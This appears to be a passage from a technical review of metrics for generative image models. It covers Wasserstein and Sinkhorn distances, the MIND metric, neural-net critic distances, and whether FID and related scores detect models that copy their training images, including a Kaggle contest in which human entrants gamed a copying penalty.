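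Other distances avoid the exponential rate. A neural-net distance does so by limiting the number of parameters in its critic networks. For a large enough $\varepsilon$, the error of the Sinkhorn divergence shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. When Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the Gaussian test with $\varepsilon=100$, 500 points were enough for a result close to zero. But with so much smoothing, the Sinkhorn divergence is closer to MMD than to the Wasserstein distance.

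### Why blur can beat a sharp image

The Wasserstein distance also depends on how we measure the distance between two images. Suppose we sum the absolute differences between their pixels, and a real image has two pixels, (1, 0), the first white and the second black. A sharp copy shifted by one pixel, (0, 1), is at distance $1+1=2$. A grey blur, (0.5, 0.5), is closer, at distance $0.5+0.5=1$, and so is a completely black image.

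The exact distance between distributions can still favour the sharp generator. If half of the real images are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), a generator with the same proportions has a distance of 0, while one that always returns grey, (0.5, 0.5), has a distance of 1. Blurry images get a smaller distance when few generated images in a batch closely match a real one. If each image has ten pixels, with one white pixel in a random position and the rest black, a perfect generator's image differs from a given real one nine times out of ten, so the average distance between single images is 1.8. An all-black image is always at a distance of 1. With a few dozen images per batch, most generated images can be matched with an identical real one, and the perfect generator gets the smaller distance. But photographs vary in so many ways that even large batches contain few close matches.

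Xu and colleagues observed the effect with real photographs. They took two separate sets of 2,000 images, grouped the training data into 50 clusters, and gradually replaced the images in one set with the centres of their clusters. The replacements reduce variety, so the distance should have risen, but the pixel-based distance fell. In another test, they shifted some images by up to four pixels or rotated them by up to 15 degrees. The photographs were nearly identical to the originals, but the pixel-based distance rose as if they came from a different distribution.

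Huang, Berard and colleagues (2017), in *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling*, trained a generator to minimise a Sinkhorn approximation of the Wasserstein distance, based on squared pixel differences. The generator produced decent but blurry digits on MNIST and nothing recognisable on CIFAR-10. They attributed the failure to CIFAR-10's higher intrinsic dimension, which increases the number of images needed.

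Huang and colleagues also expected pixel costs to fail for thin shapes at high resolution. To test this, they collected Thin-8, a set of 1,585 handwritten eights at 512 by 512 pixels. Most of each image is background, and the strokes of any two eights overlap very little, so the pixel difference barely depends on how similar their shapes are. They trained a VAE and a WGAN-GP with nearly the same architecture at three resolutions. The WGAN-GP's digits were sharp at all three, but at high resolution the VAE's strokes turned grey, and some of its images looked like an average of two eights.

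This is only indirect evidence about Wasserstein distances, because a VAE does not minimise one and its overlapping codes also cause blur. Chen, Telgarsky and colleagues got clear digits when they minimised a Wasserstein distance on Thin-8 at 128 by 128 pixels. The digits looked better than a WGAN-GP's with one type of generator network and slightly worse with another, so thin strokes alone do not rule out a pixel cost. Their method compares the generator with the entire training set instead of a small batch, and they used absolute pixel differences as the cost, which gave crisper images than other costs.

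Chen, Telgarsky and colleagues' generator had more difficulty with photographs. On CIFAR-10 it had the lowest Wasserstein distance of the methods they compared, but its images were blurrier than those of a GAN. On CelebA its faces were clear, though partly because they resembled an average face, with little variety in expression or background. The researchers suspect that minimizing the distance favors covering every group of images over making each image sharp, since leaving out a whole group means moving mass a long way, which increases the distance.

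Better approximations did not improve the images in other studies either. *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (2019) compares several ways of training WGANs and finds that the method that estimates the distance most accurately does not produce the best-looking images. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger network on CelebA. The method that closely approximated the distance between batches produced blurry faces, similar to the cluster centres from their earlier test. Training with a gradient penalty produced realistic faces despite estimating the distance poorly.

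They then tried to separate the two obstacles by training with Sinkhorn divergences, which need fewer images. The faces remained blurry for values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 100, and they concluded that the pixel cost caused the blur. The test does not fully isolate the cost, because low values of $\varepsilon$ still require many images and high values change the distance. But together with the CIFAR-10 result from the semi-discrete solver, which doesn't use small batches of real images, it is fairly strong evidence that more data alone would not fix the problem.

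### Moving features instead of pixels

The Wasserstein distance can also be computed from distances between image features extracted by a pretrained network. Xu and colleagues did this with a 34-layer network trained on ImageNet. The Wasserstein distance then rose when they replaced real images with cluster centres and barely changed when they shifted or rotated photographs. But it needed at least 1,000 images to distinguish a GAN's output from real photographs, more than MMD or FID did. Because of this and the computation required for matching, they considered it less practical than the alternatives.

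The Monge Inception Distance (MIND) keeps the features and reduces both costs by slicing. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, describe a calculation that never fits a Gaussian:

1. Extract Inception features from $n$ real and $n$ generated images.
2. Draw $M$ random directions in feature space.
3. Project both sets of features onto each direction and sort the results.
4. Average the squared differences between values of the same rank, over all ranks and directions, and multiply by $3d$.

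Writing $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ for the $j$-th smallest generated and real values along direction $i$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{MIND}=\frac{3d}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(a_{ij}-b_{ij})^2$$

With $d=2048$, the factor $3d$ is 6,144. Berthet and colleagues chose it so that MIND values would resemble FIDs late in training, but the two are not interchangeable. For example, MIND is three times FID if the generated features differ from the real ones only by a shift.

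The recommended sample size for MIND is 5,000 images, compared with the usual 50,000 for FID. Most of the evidence comes from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. With 5,000 images, MIND reliably separated the model's output from real photographs, while FID needed more than 10,000. MIND was also better than FID at ordering photographs by the strength of three kinds of damage: blur, faint rectangles and the addition of CelebA faces. About 100 directions worked almost as well as 1,000, but 10 were too few.

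On the same type of processor, MIND with 5,000 images took less than a hundredth as long as FID and used less than a tenth of the memory. These timings exclude feature extraction. If the generator is slow, producing only a tenth as many images saves more time than the faster calculation does.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from dropping the Gaussian fit. Berthet and colleagues also tested a sliced FID, which compares only the mean and standard deviation along each direction. Sliced FID and MMD both ranked five stages of the diffusion model's training about as reliably as MIND did. For that task, slicing seems to have mattered more than comparing the full shape of the distributions.

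The shape mattered more when they tried to cheat the metrics. They started with 4,096 copies of a single image and made invisible changes to push the features towards a set of points with the same mean and covariance as those of real photographs. FID fell to 11.2% of its original value and sliced FID to 4.2%. MIND fell less, to 31.1%, but this was still an improvement of more than two thirds for images that all looked like the same picture.

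Random directions can also miss differences between distributions. FID cannot distinguish the earlier example of 2,048 independent coin tosses from a Gaussian. With unlimited samples, MIND would be above zero but below 0.01, because a random projection adds up many small independent contributions, and their sum is almost exactly Gaussian. Inception features are not independent, so the loss of sensitivity may be much smaller in practice.

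Berthet and colleagues compared MIND with the ordinary FID estimate but not with the newer debiased ones, and they did not test it against human judgements. MIND uses Inception features by default, so it also misses differences between images that those features don't capture, although the same calculation works with DINOv2 or any other extractor.

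## What does a neural-net distance measure?

FID, CMMD and MIND all take their features from a network that somebody trained earlier for another purpose. For a neural-net distance, researchers train a network for the comparison itself. The definition is the dual formula for the Wasserstein-1 distance with a different class of functions. Instead of all 1-Lipschitz functions, it allows only networks of one fixed architecture and size:

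$$d_{\mathrm{NN}}(p,q)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F_{\mathrm{NN}}}\big|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[f(y)]\big|$$

Each network $f$ is a critic that takes an image and returns one number. The distance is the largest gap that any critic in the class can achieve between its average outputs on real and generated images. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) gave the distance its name.

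The size of the critic matters even in one dimension. Suppose half of the real data are at −1 and half at 1, while the generator always returns 0. The Wasserstein distance is 1, because every point has to move by 1. Linear critics, $f(x)=ax$, average 0 on both distributions, so they give a distance of 0. A critic with a single ReLU unit, $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, averages 0.5 on the real data and 0 on the generated data. No single unit with a slope of at most 1 can do better, so the distance is 0.5. Two units can add up to $|x|$, which gives a distance of 1, the same as the Wasserstein distance.

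### Training an independent critic

The value of a GAN's critic during training is a poor score for the generator. The two networks train against each other, so the value depends partly on which is ahead. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), which introduced the WGAN, reported that the critic's value followed the visual quality of the samples. But when Stanczuk and colleagues trained a WGAN-GP on CelebA, the value did not fall even though the faces improved. The value also can't be used to score a VAE, which has no critic.

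An independent critic works for any generator:

1. Freeze the generator, so that its distribution stops changing.
2. Start a new critic with random weights.
3. Train it on batches of generated images and of real images that the generator did not train on. Each step raises the critic's average output on the real images relative to the generated ones, within some limit on its slope.
4. After a set number of steps, freeze the critic too and report the gap between its two averages, preferably on images it has not seen.

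Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, give an example of a neural-net distance for 32×32-pixel images. Their critic is a convolutional network trained with the WGAN-GP objective. Training uses about 25 million generated images. They gradually lower the learning rate and average the critic's weights over recent steps to reduce noise in the result.

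Gulrajani and colleagues depart from the last step of the recipe by scoring the critic on the same real images it was trained on, though these images are new to the generator. A large critic can partly memorise them, which raises the value. If the critic is instead scored on images it was not trained on, the gap is on average no larger than the true neural-net distance, because no critic in the class beats the best one. It is too low if training did not find the best critic. Both estimates are biased, and Gulrajani and colleagues note that Bińkowski and colleagues had already proved this of all such estimators.

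### Weight clipping and the gradient penalty

Multiplying a critic's output by 10 also multiplies the gap by 10, so without a limit on the critic the maximum gap would be infinite. In Arora and colleagues' theory, the output stays between 0 and 1. WGANs limit the critic's slope instead of its output, and there are two common ways to do this.

**Weight clipping** moves any weight outside a small interval, originally −0.01 to 0.01, back to the nearest end of the interval after every update. This limits the critic's slope, but the limit depends on the architecture and is generally not 1. If the critics were all the functions with a slope of at most $K$, the result would be $K$ times the Wasserstein distance. Small changes to the interval can greatly change the scale of the distance. In a five-layer ReLU network without constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by $2^5$, so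 widening the interval to ±0.02 would multiply the distance between the same two sets of images by 32.

**Gradient penalty.** The WGAN-GP critic can have weights of any size, but it pays for slopes that differ from 1:

$$\max_f\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[f(y)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[(\|\nabla f(\tilde x)\|-1)^2\big]$$

Here $\tilde x$ is a random point on the line between a real image and a generated one, and $\lambda$ is usually 10. The penalty discourages slopes above 1 but still allows them, so the gap can exceed the Wasserstein distance. If there is one real image and one generated image, 20 apart, a critic with slope $a$ between them has a gap of $20a$ and a penalty of $10(a-1)^2$. The gap minus the penalty is largest at a slope of 2, where the gap is 40, twice the Wasserstein distance. If the images are only 2 apart, the best slope is 1.1 and the gap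 is 2.2. The exaggeration depends on the distance, so no single conversion factor corrects it.

*Wasserstein GAN* describes its critic's loss as an estimate of the Wasserstein distance "up to constant factors" that depend on how the critic's slope is limited. Values from a clipped critic and a critic with a gradient penalty are therefore on different scales, as are values from two clipped critics with different architectures.

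### How many images are enough?

Two samples from the same distribution can be far apart in Wasserstein distance, as the CelebA batches were. Arora and colleagues prove this for a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, scaled so that a typical draw has length 1. Unless the number of draws is exponential in $d$, a new draw is almost certainly at least 1.2 away from all of them. A perfect generator's sample and the real sample are then at least 1.1 apart in Wasserstein distance.

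The opposite error is also possible. With enough draws from a generator that stores the training images, the measured distance to the training set is close to 0, but the generator's true distance to the Gaussian is at least 1.1.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same problem. Two finite samples from a continuous distribution have no points in common, so their divergence is always $\log 2$, the maximum. Blurring both samples with a little Gaussian noise hardly lowers it.

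A neural-net distance needs far fewer images. Let the critic have $s$ parameters and outputs between 0 and 1, and let $L$ be the most its output can change per unit of change in the parameters. Arora and colleagues prove that the distance between samples is very likely to be within $\delta$ of the true neural-net distance if each sample has at least

$$n\;\ge\;C\,\frac{s\,\log(Ls/\delta)}{\delta^2}$$

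images, where $C$ is a constant. The proof has four steps:

1. Take one fixed critic. Its average output over $n$ images is off by more than $\delta/4$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-n\delta^2/8}$, as for any average of independent numbers between 0 and 1.
2. There are infinitely many critics, but nearly identical parameters give nearly identical outputs. A finite list can therefore represent them all, such that every critic has a neighbour on the list whose output differs by at most $\delta/8$ on any image. The logarithm of the list's length is roughly $s\log(Ls/\delta)$.
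3. The probability that any critic on the list is off by more than $\delta/4$ is at most the length of the list times the probability from step 1. This is tiny once $n\delta^2$ is a sufficiently large multiple of $s\log(Ls/\delta)$.
4. For a critic that is not on the list, replacing it with its neighbour changes the true average and the sample average by at most $\delta/8$ each. Its error is thus at most $\delta/4+\delta/8+\delta/8=\delta/2$. The same holds for the generated images, so every critic's gap is within $\delta$ of its true value, and so is the largest gap.

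The dimension $d$ of the images does not appear in the formula. Halving the error takes about four times as many images, compared with $2^d$ times as many for the Wasserstein distance. The bound also covers all critics at once, so it holds even if the generator trained on the same real images.

For a modern critic, though, the guarantee is of little practical use. With a million parameters and a tolerance of 0.1, $s/\delta^2$ is already 100 million, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The theorem gives a sufficient number of images, so fewer may be enough. The value of $L$ is also usually unknown. *Statistical Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks for Distribution Estimation* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2020) lists this as a limitation and describes later bounds that depend explicitly on the architecture. The first of these grew exponentially with the critic's depth, but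 a later one avoids this growth by limiting the size of each layer's weight matrix.

### The price of needing fewer images

Suppose a generator stores $n$ random real images, with $n$ as large as the theorem's formula requires, and returns one of them at random each time. Because the stored images are a sample from the real distribution, the theorem implies that the generator's neural-net distance to that distribution is at most about $\delta$. A critic with $s$ parameters may therefore be unable to tell the full variety of real images from a collection of roughly $s/\delta^2$ pictures, ignoring the logarithm. Arora and colleagues point out that showing the critic more real images would not help, because the limit comes from the critic's size.

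Gulrajani and colleagues give a more general argument about any score that a small sample can estimate accurately. Suppose 1,000 images are always enough, and a generator picks its images at random from a million stored outputs of a better generator. The chance that 1,000 picks contain no repeats is about 60%. A sample without repeats looks exactly like one from the better generator, so the two generators must have nearly the same score. There is therefore a trade-off between needing few images and detecting limited variety. Training a large critic on millions of generated images is an attempt at a compromise, since the critic can learn to recognise repeated pictures. In tests by Gulrajani and colleagues, a critic with a quarter as many channels per layer was much less sensitive to limited variety.

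The critic can also grow with the number of real images. Chen, Liao and colleagues prove that a GAN trained this way approaches the real distribution in Wasserstein distance, if the real distribution has a smooth density on a bounded, convex region and training finds the best networks. But the error shrinks only as about $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. For $d=20$, halving it takes about four million times as many images, so the large critic has the same sample-size problem as the Wasserstein distance.

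### When a small distance does mean closeness

The generator that a small critic fails to detect is unusual because it only returns pictures from a fixed list. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, asked whether a critic could do better on a restricted class of generators. They looked for critics whose distance between any two distributions in the class is small only when the Wasserstein distance is also small.

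For Gaussians, one ReLU unit is enough. If the critics are $f(x)=\max(0,v^\top x+b)$ with $\|v\|\le1$ and a suitable limit on $b$, then

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt d}\,\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}}\,W_1(p,q)\;\le\;d_{\mathrm{NN}}(p,q)\;\le\;W_1(p,q)$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ limit the standard deviations in any direction and $c$ is a constant. The factor $1/\sqrt d$ arises because a single unit looks at the data along only one direction.

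For generators that are invertible networks, the argument uses the KL divergence. Adding the divergences in both directions gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the gap achieved by the critic $f(x)=\log p(x)-\log q(x)$. If the class contains this critic, the neural-net distance is at least the sum of the two divergences. Bai and colleagues show that a network slightly deeper than the generator can compute this critic, and that the sum is at least a constant times $W_1(p,q)^2$. A small neural-net distance therefore implies a small Wasserstein distance, and the number of images needed grows only polynomially with the dimension. They extend the result to generators with fewer inputs than outputs, as in a typical GAN, by adding a little noise to both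 distributions.

This does not contradict the earlier result about stored pictures, because an invertible network with bounded weights can't restrict its output to a finite list of pictures. But the guarantees assume that the real distribution belongs to the same class as the generators, and Bai and colleagues cite evidence that invertible networks cannot match the distribution of real images exactly.

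Bai and colleagues also ran small experiments outside the theorems' assumptions. They trained WGANs on points along a circle and along a spiral in two dimensions, and periodically trained a separate critic from scratch. Its value rose and fell with the Wasserstein distance, which is easy to compute accurately in two dimensions. Ordinary critics can therefore track the Wasserstein distance without a special design, at least for simple shapes. The researchers suspect that GANs lose variety mainly because training fails to find the best networks, but they did not test this on photographs.

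### How far the value is from the Wasserstein distance

The dual formula implies that dividing a critic's gap by its steepest slope gives a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance. Two studies measured how far critics' estimates fall short of the exact distance.

*How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* compares critics on pairs of small image sets, 512 images each, for which exact matching is feasible. The critics had two hidden layers and trained for 500 steps. These are the values for CIFAR-10, without any correction for slope:

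| Method | Trained on batches of 64 | Trained on all 512 images at once |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 2.34 | 4.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 3.59 | 11.10 |
| c-transform | 24.16 | 24.77 |
| Exact distance | 24.78 | 24.78 |

With the gradient penalty, changing only the batch size tripled the value. On CelebA with batches of 64, clipping even gave a higher value than the penalty (15.2 against 10.1). Both values were well below the exact distance of 43.1, partly because training was short, but neither method had fully settled after 15,000 steps in a longer run.

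The c-transform does not limit the slope. The network supplies a value $f(x_j)$ for each real image in the batch, and a formula gives the matching value for each generated image $y$:

$$f^c(y)=\min_j\big(\|x_j-y\|-f(x_j)\big)$$

For any network, the sum of the two averages is at most the exact distance between the two batches. A small network came very close to the exact distance this way, so its size was not the main obstacle to reaching it.

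Stanczuk and colleagues trained a WGAN-GP critic for 300,000 steps on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, whose exact Wasserstein distance was 41.21. In GAN training, the critic usually gets at most ten steps before the generator changes. After training the critic, they divided the gap between its average outputs on the two sets by the steepest slope they found. The result was only about a tenth of the exact distance, and no combination of penalty strength, batch size, learning rate and architecture they tried brought it close.

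In both studies, however, the two sets came from the same dataset. If they were chosen at random, the distributions behind them were identical, and the exact distance was large only because no two photographs match. A critic would have to respond to thousands of images individually to reach 41.21. Arora and colleagues' theorem predicts that a critic too small to do this will give a value near zero, which is the correct distance between the two distributions. The low values show that the critics failed to compute the distance between samples, but they aren't evidence that critics make bad scores.

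Another experiment by Stanczuk and colleagues avoids this objection. They trained a WGAN-GP on eight clusters of points in two dimensions, where 1,000 points give a reasonable estimate of the true distance. At the end of training, the Wasserstein distance was 6.92 times the critic's slope-corrected value. The exact ratio means little, because both numbers were small by then and the generator had kept changing while the critic trained. But the experiment confirms that the two quantities differ even when samples are not scarce.

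Researchers should therefore treat a critic's value as a distinct measure rather than as an estimate of the Wasserstein distance. A closer estimate would not necessarily be a better measure, since the methods that approximated the distance more closely also produced blurrier faces.

### Merits and costs in practice

An independent critic needs no labels and no pretrained network, so it suits data for which Inception's features make little sense. Gulrajani and colleagues mention a 2015 study that used one to evaluate generated text. The critic's architecture also determines which differences affect the distance. Moving an object by a few pixels has little effect on a convolutional critic's output, but a larger effect on a pixel-based Wasserstein distance. There is some evidence that such critics' rankings match human preferences. In a 2018 study by Daniel Jiwoong Im and colleagues, which Gulrajani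 and colleagues summarise, people compared sets of 100 images from different generators, and their preferences matched the critics' rankings in the vast majority of cases.

The main drawback of a neural-net distance is the computation it requires. Every score requires training a network, and 25 million generated images is 500 times as many as FID usually uses. Generating that many is feasible for a GAN, which needs one network pass per image, but a diffusion model with 250 steps would need more than six billion passes.

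The result also depends on the architecture, the training schedule and possibly even the software version. Gulrajani and colleagues consider it crucial that everyone use the same implementation, and they offered theirs as a test case, not a new standard. The limited number of real test images also adds error, though perhaps little enough for ranking models. When the team scored 64 GANs against 10,000 test images and again against 1.29 million, the two sets of values were strongly correlated.

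Even the way researchers supply the generated images can reverse a result. In *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020) added random noise to stored MNIST digits. When the critic received freshly noised images throughout its training, more noise gave a better score, and 1,000 stored digits with heavy noise scored better than 60,000 clean ones. Fresh noise makes every copy different, so the critic can't learn the stored digits one by one. When they noised 60,000 images once and reused them, more noise gave a worse score, as it should. For images from GANs, the two procedures gave only slightly different values.

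All of these experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and none includes a diffusion model. An independent critic may also give better scores to generators trained against a similar critic, which would make its comparisons between GANs and VAEs questionable.

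## Do these metrics notice a model that copies its training images?

The Inception score and FID mostly do not detect copying. On CIFAR-10, a stored copy of the training set scores better than a GAN on both, even when FID uses test images as the reference. An independent critic can penalise copying if it trains on millions of generated images, although adding heavy noise to the copies can remove the penalty. Researchers check whether a current generator copies by searching its output for training images, and they report the result separately from FID.

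### Why the sample has to be large

If 1,000 images are enough to estimate a score accurately, the score will be almost the same for a generator and for a stored list of a million of its outputs, because 1,000 random draws from the list usually contain no repeats. Gulrajani and colleagues state more generally that if $m$ generated images are always enough to estimate a score with an error below $\epsilon$, then the scores of a good generator and of a stored list of $m^2$ of its outputs differ by less than $2\epsilon$.

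The same argument applies when the good generator is the real distribution and the stored list is the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the square root of 50,000 is about 224. If 224 images are enough to estimate a score accurately, the stored training set must get an almost perfect score.

FID needs far more than 224 images, so the argument above doesn't cover it, but a simpler argument shows that it can miss copying too. A training set of 50,000 real images and a set of 50,000 images from a perfect generator are both random samples from the same distribution, so they get the same FID on average when measured against held-out images. A score can distinguish a model that copies its training set from a perfect generator only if the sample is so large that the copied images repeat many times.

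Gulrajani and colleagues therefore propose, as a minimum standard for a benchmark, that a useful generator should score better than the training set. If a metric gives the training set a nearly perfect score, almost no generator could do better.

### Scoring the training set

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a WGAN-GP. They call their neural-net distance, with its 25 million generated images, the CNN divergence. Lower is better for every measure except the Inception score:

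| Measure | GAN | Stored training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inception score | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| CNN divergence against training images | 12.8 | 0.0002 |
| CNN divergence against test images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

The GAN wins only in the last row, where the critic receives each stored picture about 500 times during its training and can learn to recognise it. The comparison needs test images because the CNN divergence between the training set and itself is practically zero.

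This GAN was weak even for its time, and a better one would have a lower FID. But even a perfect generator could, on average, only match the 5.63, so FID against test images cannot reward a generator for making new pictures.

In another experiment, the team trained a WGAN-GP on ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels and asked how many stored training images it takes to beat it:

| Measure | Stored images needed |
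|---|---|
| Inception score | 32 |
| FID | 1,024 |
| CNN divergence, small critic | 32,768 |
| CNN divergence | More than 1 million |

The result for FID is surprising, because 1,024 feature vectors cannot vary in all 2,048 directions and the missing variance worsens the score. Evidently it did so less than the GAN's unrealistic images did. Gulrajani and colleagues expected the GAN to produce at least 100,000 visibly different pictures, so the source with the better FID had perhaps a hundredth of the GAN's variety.

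The CNN divergence can also reveal partial memorisation during training. The researchers trained a larger GAN on 50,000 ImageNet pictures and scored it every 2,000 steps, with a new critic each time. The distances to training and held-out images both fell throughout, but the distance to the training images ended well below the distance to the held-out images. When the measurement was repeated 50 times on one GAN, the results varied by only about 0.5%.

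Finally, they compared three kinds of generator on CIFAR-10, using test images as the reference. PixelCNN++ generates an image one pixel at a time and, like the VAE, learns by maximum likelihood.

| Source of images | CNN divergence |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 12.97 |
| Stored training set | 14.62 |
| PixelCNN++ | 16.17 |
| VAE | 18.11 |

By this measure, only the GAN did better than copying. Gulrajani and colleagues caution that it may have won because its training objective closely resembles the critic's. The GAN was also the best of 64 with randomly chosen settings, while the team trained only ten PixelCNN++ models and ten VAEs, all with their authors' settings. So although the result is good evidence that a GAN can beat the training set on this measure, it only weakly supports ranking GANs above the other two types of model.

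The small test set adds another uncertainty, because the strong correlation between scores from small and large test sets was measured only on GANs. The order of a GAN, a VAE and a stored training set might change with a larger test set.

### Fake diversity

Adding fresh noise to each copy can also hide a generator's copying. Thanh-Tung and Tran call the result "fake diversity", and it explains why 1,000 heavily noised digits scored better than 60,000 clean ones in their MNIST test. With heavy noise, the critic also gave 10,000 and 60,000 stored digits the same score.

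Their remedy is to train the critic on a fixed set of generated images. This helps detect copying only if that set is much larger than the training set, because otherwise a generator that returns each training image once supplies as much variety as a perfect one. Their noise test used 60,000 images, the same number as in MNIST's training set, so it shows that the remedy penalises noise but not that it detects a generator that copies the whole training set.

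Thanh-Tung and Tran also propose a measure based on how the generator's output changes as its input moves steadily from one noise vector to another. If the generator has memorised its training images, the output stays close to one of them and then jumps to the next. They record the fastest change along each of many such paths and add the average to an ordinary distance. The measure distinguished between several GANs trained on MNIST, but it requires access to the generator, and they left open how to weight its two parts.

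### A competition with a penalty for copying

Fake diversity from noise made little difference to the scores of the GANs that Thanh-Tung and Tran tested. Copying can matter more when people have an incentive to do it, as Bai, Raffel and Lin (2021) found in *On Training Sample Memorization*. They ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entrants received 20,579 photographs of dogs and had to submit code that generated 10,000 new ones at 64 by 64 pixels. The code had nine hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. The top five teams won $2,000 each. In two months, 924 teams made more than 11,000 submissions.

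The organisers expected copying, so they multiplied FID by a penalty. Let $s$ be the average distance from a generated image to the nearest training image:

$$s=\frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{x\in S_g}\min_{t\in S_t}\Big(1-\frac{|\langle x,t\rangle|}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}\Big)$$

Here $S_g$ and $S_t$ are the features of the generated and training images. The memorisation-informed FID (MiFID) is

$$\mathrm{MiFID}=\begin{cases}\mathrm{FID}/(s+\epsilon)&\text{if } s<\tau\\ \mathrm{FID}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

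where $\tau$ is a threshold and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If $s$ is 0.05 and below the threshold, the penalty multiplies FID by about 20.

Entrants copied anyway. The organisers read the code of the 1,000 best submissions and found four methods:

- **Memorisation GANs.** The entrant trained a discriminator on the training images alone, froze it, and then trained a generator against it. Each input to the generator was a code for one particular training image.
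- **Direct mapping.** A network learned to turn each of a list of codes into one training image.
- **Reconstruction.** An autoencoder received the training images and returned slightly compressed versions, which could escape the penalty. A VAE could do the same if its codes came from encoded training images instead of random draws.
- **Alteration.** The code cropped, warped or blended training images, or added noise to them.

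These submissions had the best raw FIDs. Memorisation GANs were among the top performers, and after a long debate the organisers banned them.

MiFID separated most copiers from legitimate entries, but not all. The organisers chose the final threshold after the contest, let penalised teams appeal, and checked code by hand for copiers that MiFID had missed. They recommend MiFID for screening competition entries, not as a general replacement for FID. MiFID also misses occasional copying because $s$ is an average. If 1% of a generator's images are exact copies, $s$ falls by only about 1%.

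Among the legitimate entries, FID and the distance to the training images had a correlation above 0.95. Bai, Raffel and Lin took this as a sign of widespread unintentional memorisation. However, more realistic generated dogs are closer to all real dogs, including those in the training set. The organisers acknowledged this but noted that the correlation was also high among the top 100 entries, whose quality people could barely tell apart. A better test would have been to measure distances to dogs that the generators had never trained on. If those distances fell just as much, copying would not be the explanation.

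### Searching for copies

The direct approach is to compare generated images with the training set one by one. Raw pixel distance is misleading, since a picture of plain sky is close to many others. *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a calibrated distance that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2023:

$$\ell(\hat x,x)=\frac{\|\hat x-x\|}{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\in S}\|\hat x-y\|}$$

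Here $\hat x$ is the generated image, $x$ a training image, $S$ the set of training images nearest to $\hat x$, and $\alpha$ a constant. A small value means $\hat x$ is much closer to $x$ than to its other neighbours. Carlini and colleagues generated about a million images with 16 diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and found copies of 1,280 training images.

*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses a simpler rule and counts a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This rule can miss copies of images that appear twice in the training set, because both distances are then small.

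Stein and colleagues applied the calibrated distance to 100,000 images from each of their 41 generators. They found exact copies from most CIFAR-10 generators, but no conclusive cases for ImageNet, FFHQ or bedrooms. Some generated ImageNet and bedroom images reproduced the content of a training photograph without matching its pixels. They did not design the search to detect generators that combine pieces of several training images.

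They also tested two automatic scores for copying, AuthPct and $C_T$. When they replaced the training images with test images, which the generators could not have memorised, both scores barely changed, so they must depend mostly on something other than copying.

Many researchers use SSCD, a network trained to recognise copied images, to find copies whose pixels differ from those of the training image. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) and *Broken Memories* (2026), both on diffusion models, measure copying with SSCD and use FID only for image quality.

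*Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) selects models by both measures, because memorisation can lower FID. It found no sign of copying but checked only 50 images per setting. If 1% of a model's images were copies, a sample of 50 would contain no copies about 60% of the time.

### Does FID change when a diffusion model starts to copy?

Diffusion models trained for long enough on a small dataset eventually reproduce it. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) tracked FID and a sliced Wasserstein distance through this change, using 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Each distance was nearly the same whether computed against training or test images, even as the models went from generating new images to copying. In a typical run, both distances fell, rose and fell again, and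 Marion and Wu could not explain why. Neither the value of FID nor the gap between its training and test versions revealed the copying.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a case in which FID did gradually worsen after a diffusion model began to copy its training images. The model was trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, and its FID had improved steadily until then. The reference set was all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of which the model had never trained on, so the loss of variety could worsen the score.

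FID can improve when a model copies its training images, if the reference set consists of the copied images. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* treats FID as a secondary measure for this reason. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) simulated memorisation with real brain scans and found that FID, KID and MMD could all give misleadingly good scores.

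*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) compares four ways of training a diffusion model. These are its results with 1,000 training images, where a near-copy has a similarity above 0.9 to a training image:

| Training images | FID | Near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.26 | 33.9% |
| Partly masked | 15.73 | 10.1% |
| Noisy | 25.57 | 6.5% |
| Noisy for the high-noise steps, clean for the rest | 11.30 | 7.5% |

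In the first three rows, FID gets worse as copying decreases. The last method has the best FID and few near-copies, so a good FID doesn't require heavy copying. But its FID is only one point better than the first method's, although the first method produces more than four times as many near-copies.

### Building copying into the score

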